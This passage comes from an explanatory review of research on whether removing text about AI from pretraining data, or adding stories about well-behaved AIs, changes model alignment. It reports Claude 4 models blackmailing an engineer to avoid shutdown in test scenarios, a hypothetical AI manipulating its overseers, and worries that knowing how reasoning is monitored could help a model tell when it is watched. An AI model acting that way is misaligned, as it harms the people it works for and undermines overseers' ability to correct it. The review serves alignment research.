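The rules make mistakes like this likely. "Transformer" can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. A robot lawnmower manual that warns of dangerous blades contains a matching pair of words, as does a web page listing the goals of a school's robot club. Many of the flagged pages concerned biology and ecology. One removed page is a podcast transcript. The part printed in the paper is mostly an advert for a course on networking, but it includes a guest's remark that people would always be in "genocidal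 conflict" with another species as intelligent as they are. The paper describes this as a reference to conflict between humans and AIs.

A filter that meets the recall target could also miss more text about AI than the target suggests. Most of the hand-labelled pages came from a search for science fiction terms, a forum where people discuss AI risk, or a collection of AI safety writing, and such pages nearly always use the expected words. A story narrated by a spaceship that turns against its crew might never call the ship an AI or a robot, so a search of this kind would be unlikely to find it. It is unknown whether a model would take such a story as a description of itself.

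Tice and colleagues say that the list is probably unsuitable for training a commercial model. They wanted to learn whether text about AI matters rather than build a precise filter. For that purpose, wrongly removed pages are a problem mainly if removing them changed the answers. Training another model without a random 9.3% of the text would have helped rule this out. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests and the unfiltered one 49%, but none of these tests is specifically about AI.

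### Which text is about AI?

Even a more accurate classifier would need a definition of text about AI. A chatbot's manual, a review of *The Terminator*, a news report about a data center and a paper on detecting deception all concern AI. WebOrganizer has no AI topic and would spread these pages over several of its 24 categories.

Distinguishing text that discusses a harm from text that promotes it is less useful when filtering text about AI, because a paper warning that AI systems might deceive people also describes them doing so. If models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data, the paper could do as much damage as a thriller about a deceptive AI.

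But a model also needs safety research to reason about its own risks. In one of the test questions, the model monitors a more capable AI whose answers break no rules but seem designed to gradually change what the human overseers will accept. A model that had read nothing about this kind of manipulation would have to work it out on its own. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medical text made it easier to teach a model to decline medical questions, but declining a question takes less understanding than noticing manipulation.

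A narrower filter could target only the most harmful descriptions of AI, but which descriptions are most harmful may change as models change. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a suggestion by Hubinger (2025) that the problem may become far worse when models start to think of themselves as superhuman, because text about superhuman AI seems to be much more negative. If so, a filter that removed stories about misbehaving chatbots but kept essays on superintelligence would leave the more harmful text in the training data.

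Unwanted descriptions are hard to remove even from a small, custom-made corpus. *Social Priors* (2026) studied how descriptions of the people who use AI affect a model's willingness to trust and cooperate. Its roughly 13,000 pairs of synthetic documents were meant to exclude descriptions of AI behavior. Every document in the final set passed the filter, but some still linked AI-written text to workplace aggression or attacks on people's reputations.

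Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out only especially harmful material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Such accounts could help a model infer when someone is watching. They would keep most other discussion of misalignment, give it more context, and add examples of AIs that behave well.

### Does later training override the effect?

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has much less influence on a model's alignment than later training does. It gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which mostly behave like the helpful assistant they were trained to be and not like the AIs of science fiction.

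In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that when the model had tools and acted on its own in tests, it behaved the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to behave, most likely through science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

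The researchers then trained models on synthetic stories about AIs that behave well. Just 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test situations. A larger set, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of documents about those principles lasted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers.

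The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, gives the simpler explanation. The evidence for it is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues added good stories rather than removing bad ones. Later training also produced a larger improvement. Training on three million tokens of chats in which the assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehavior in three tests from 22% to about 1%. This partly supports the AI Futures Project's view, since later training seems to determine how a model behaves in the situations it covers, while pretraining seems to have more influence elsewhere.

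The closest attempt at a replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

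On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic chats, the two models trained on documents about AIs scored about the same as each other on most tests, and at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may matter more than how the AIs in the text behave. In tests where the models carried out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers caution that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that adding the documents earlier might work better.

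Tice and colleagues had acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They accepted that two-answer questions are simplistic, but said their models couldn't handle long tasks with tools, and that they preferred to train several small models on different text rather than a few capable ones. Their later training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt more with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, than with deception by the AI.

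To support its choice of questions, the team reports that GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that a strong model can tell which answer is misaligned, but not that a small model's choices predict what it would do. The team also deliberately made models misaligned by training them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. These models then chose the misaligned answer much more often than before, which is better evidence that the choices reflect behavior. None of the pretraining versions tested this way, including the filtered one, reliably protected against that training.

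Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tested removing text about AI, and nobody appears to have repeated that part of Tice and colleagues' experiment by early December 2026. The evidence for filtering therefore rests on their models, each trained once at a cost of about $35,000. The team removed fiction, safety research and news together, so their results can't show which of these made the difference.
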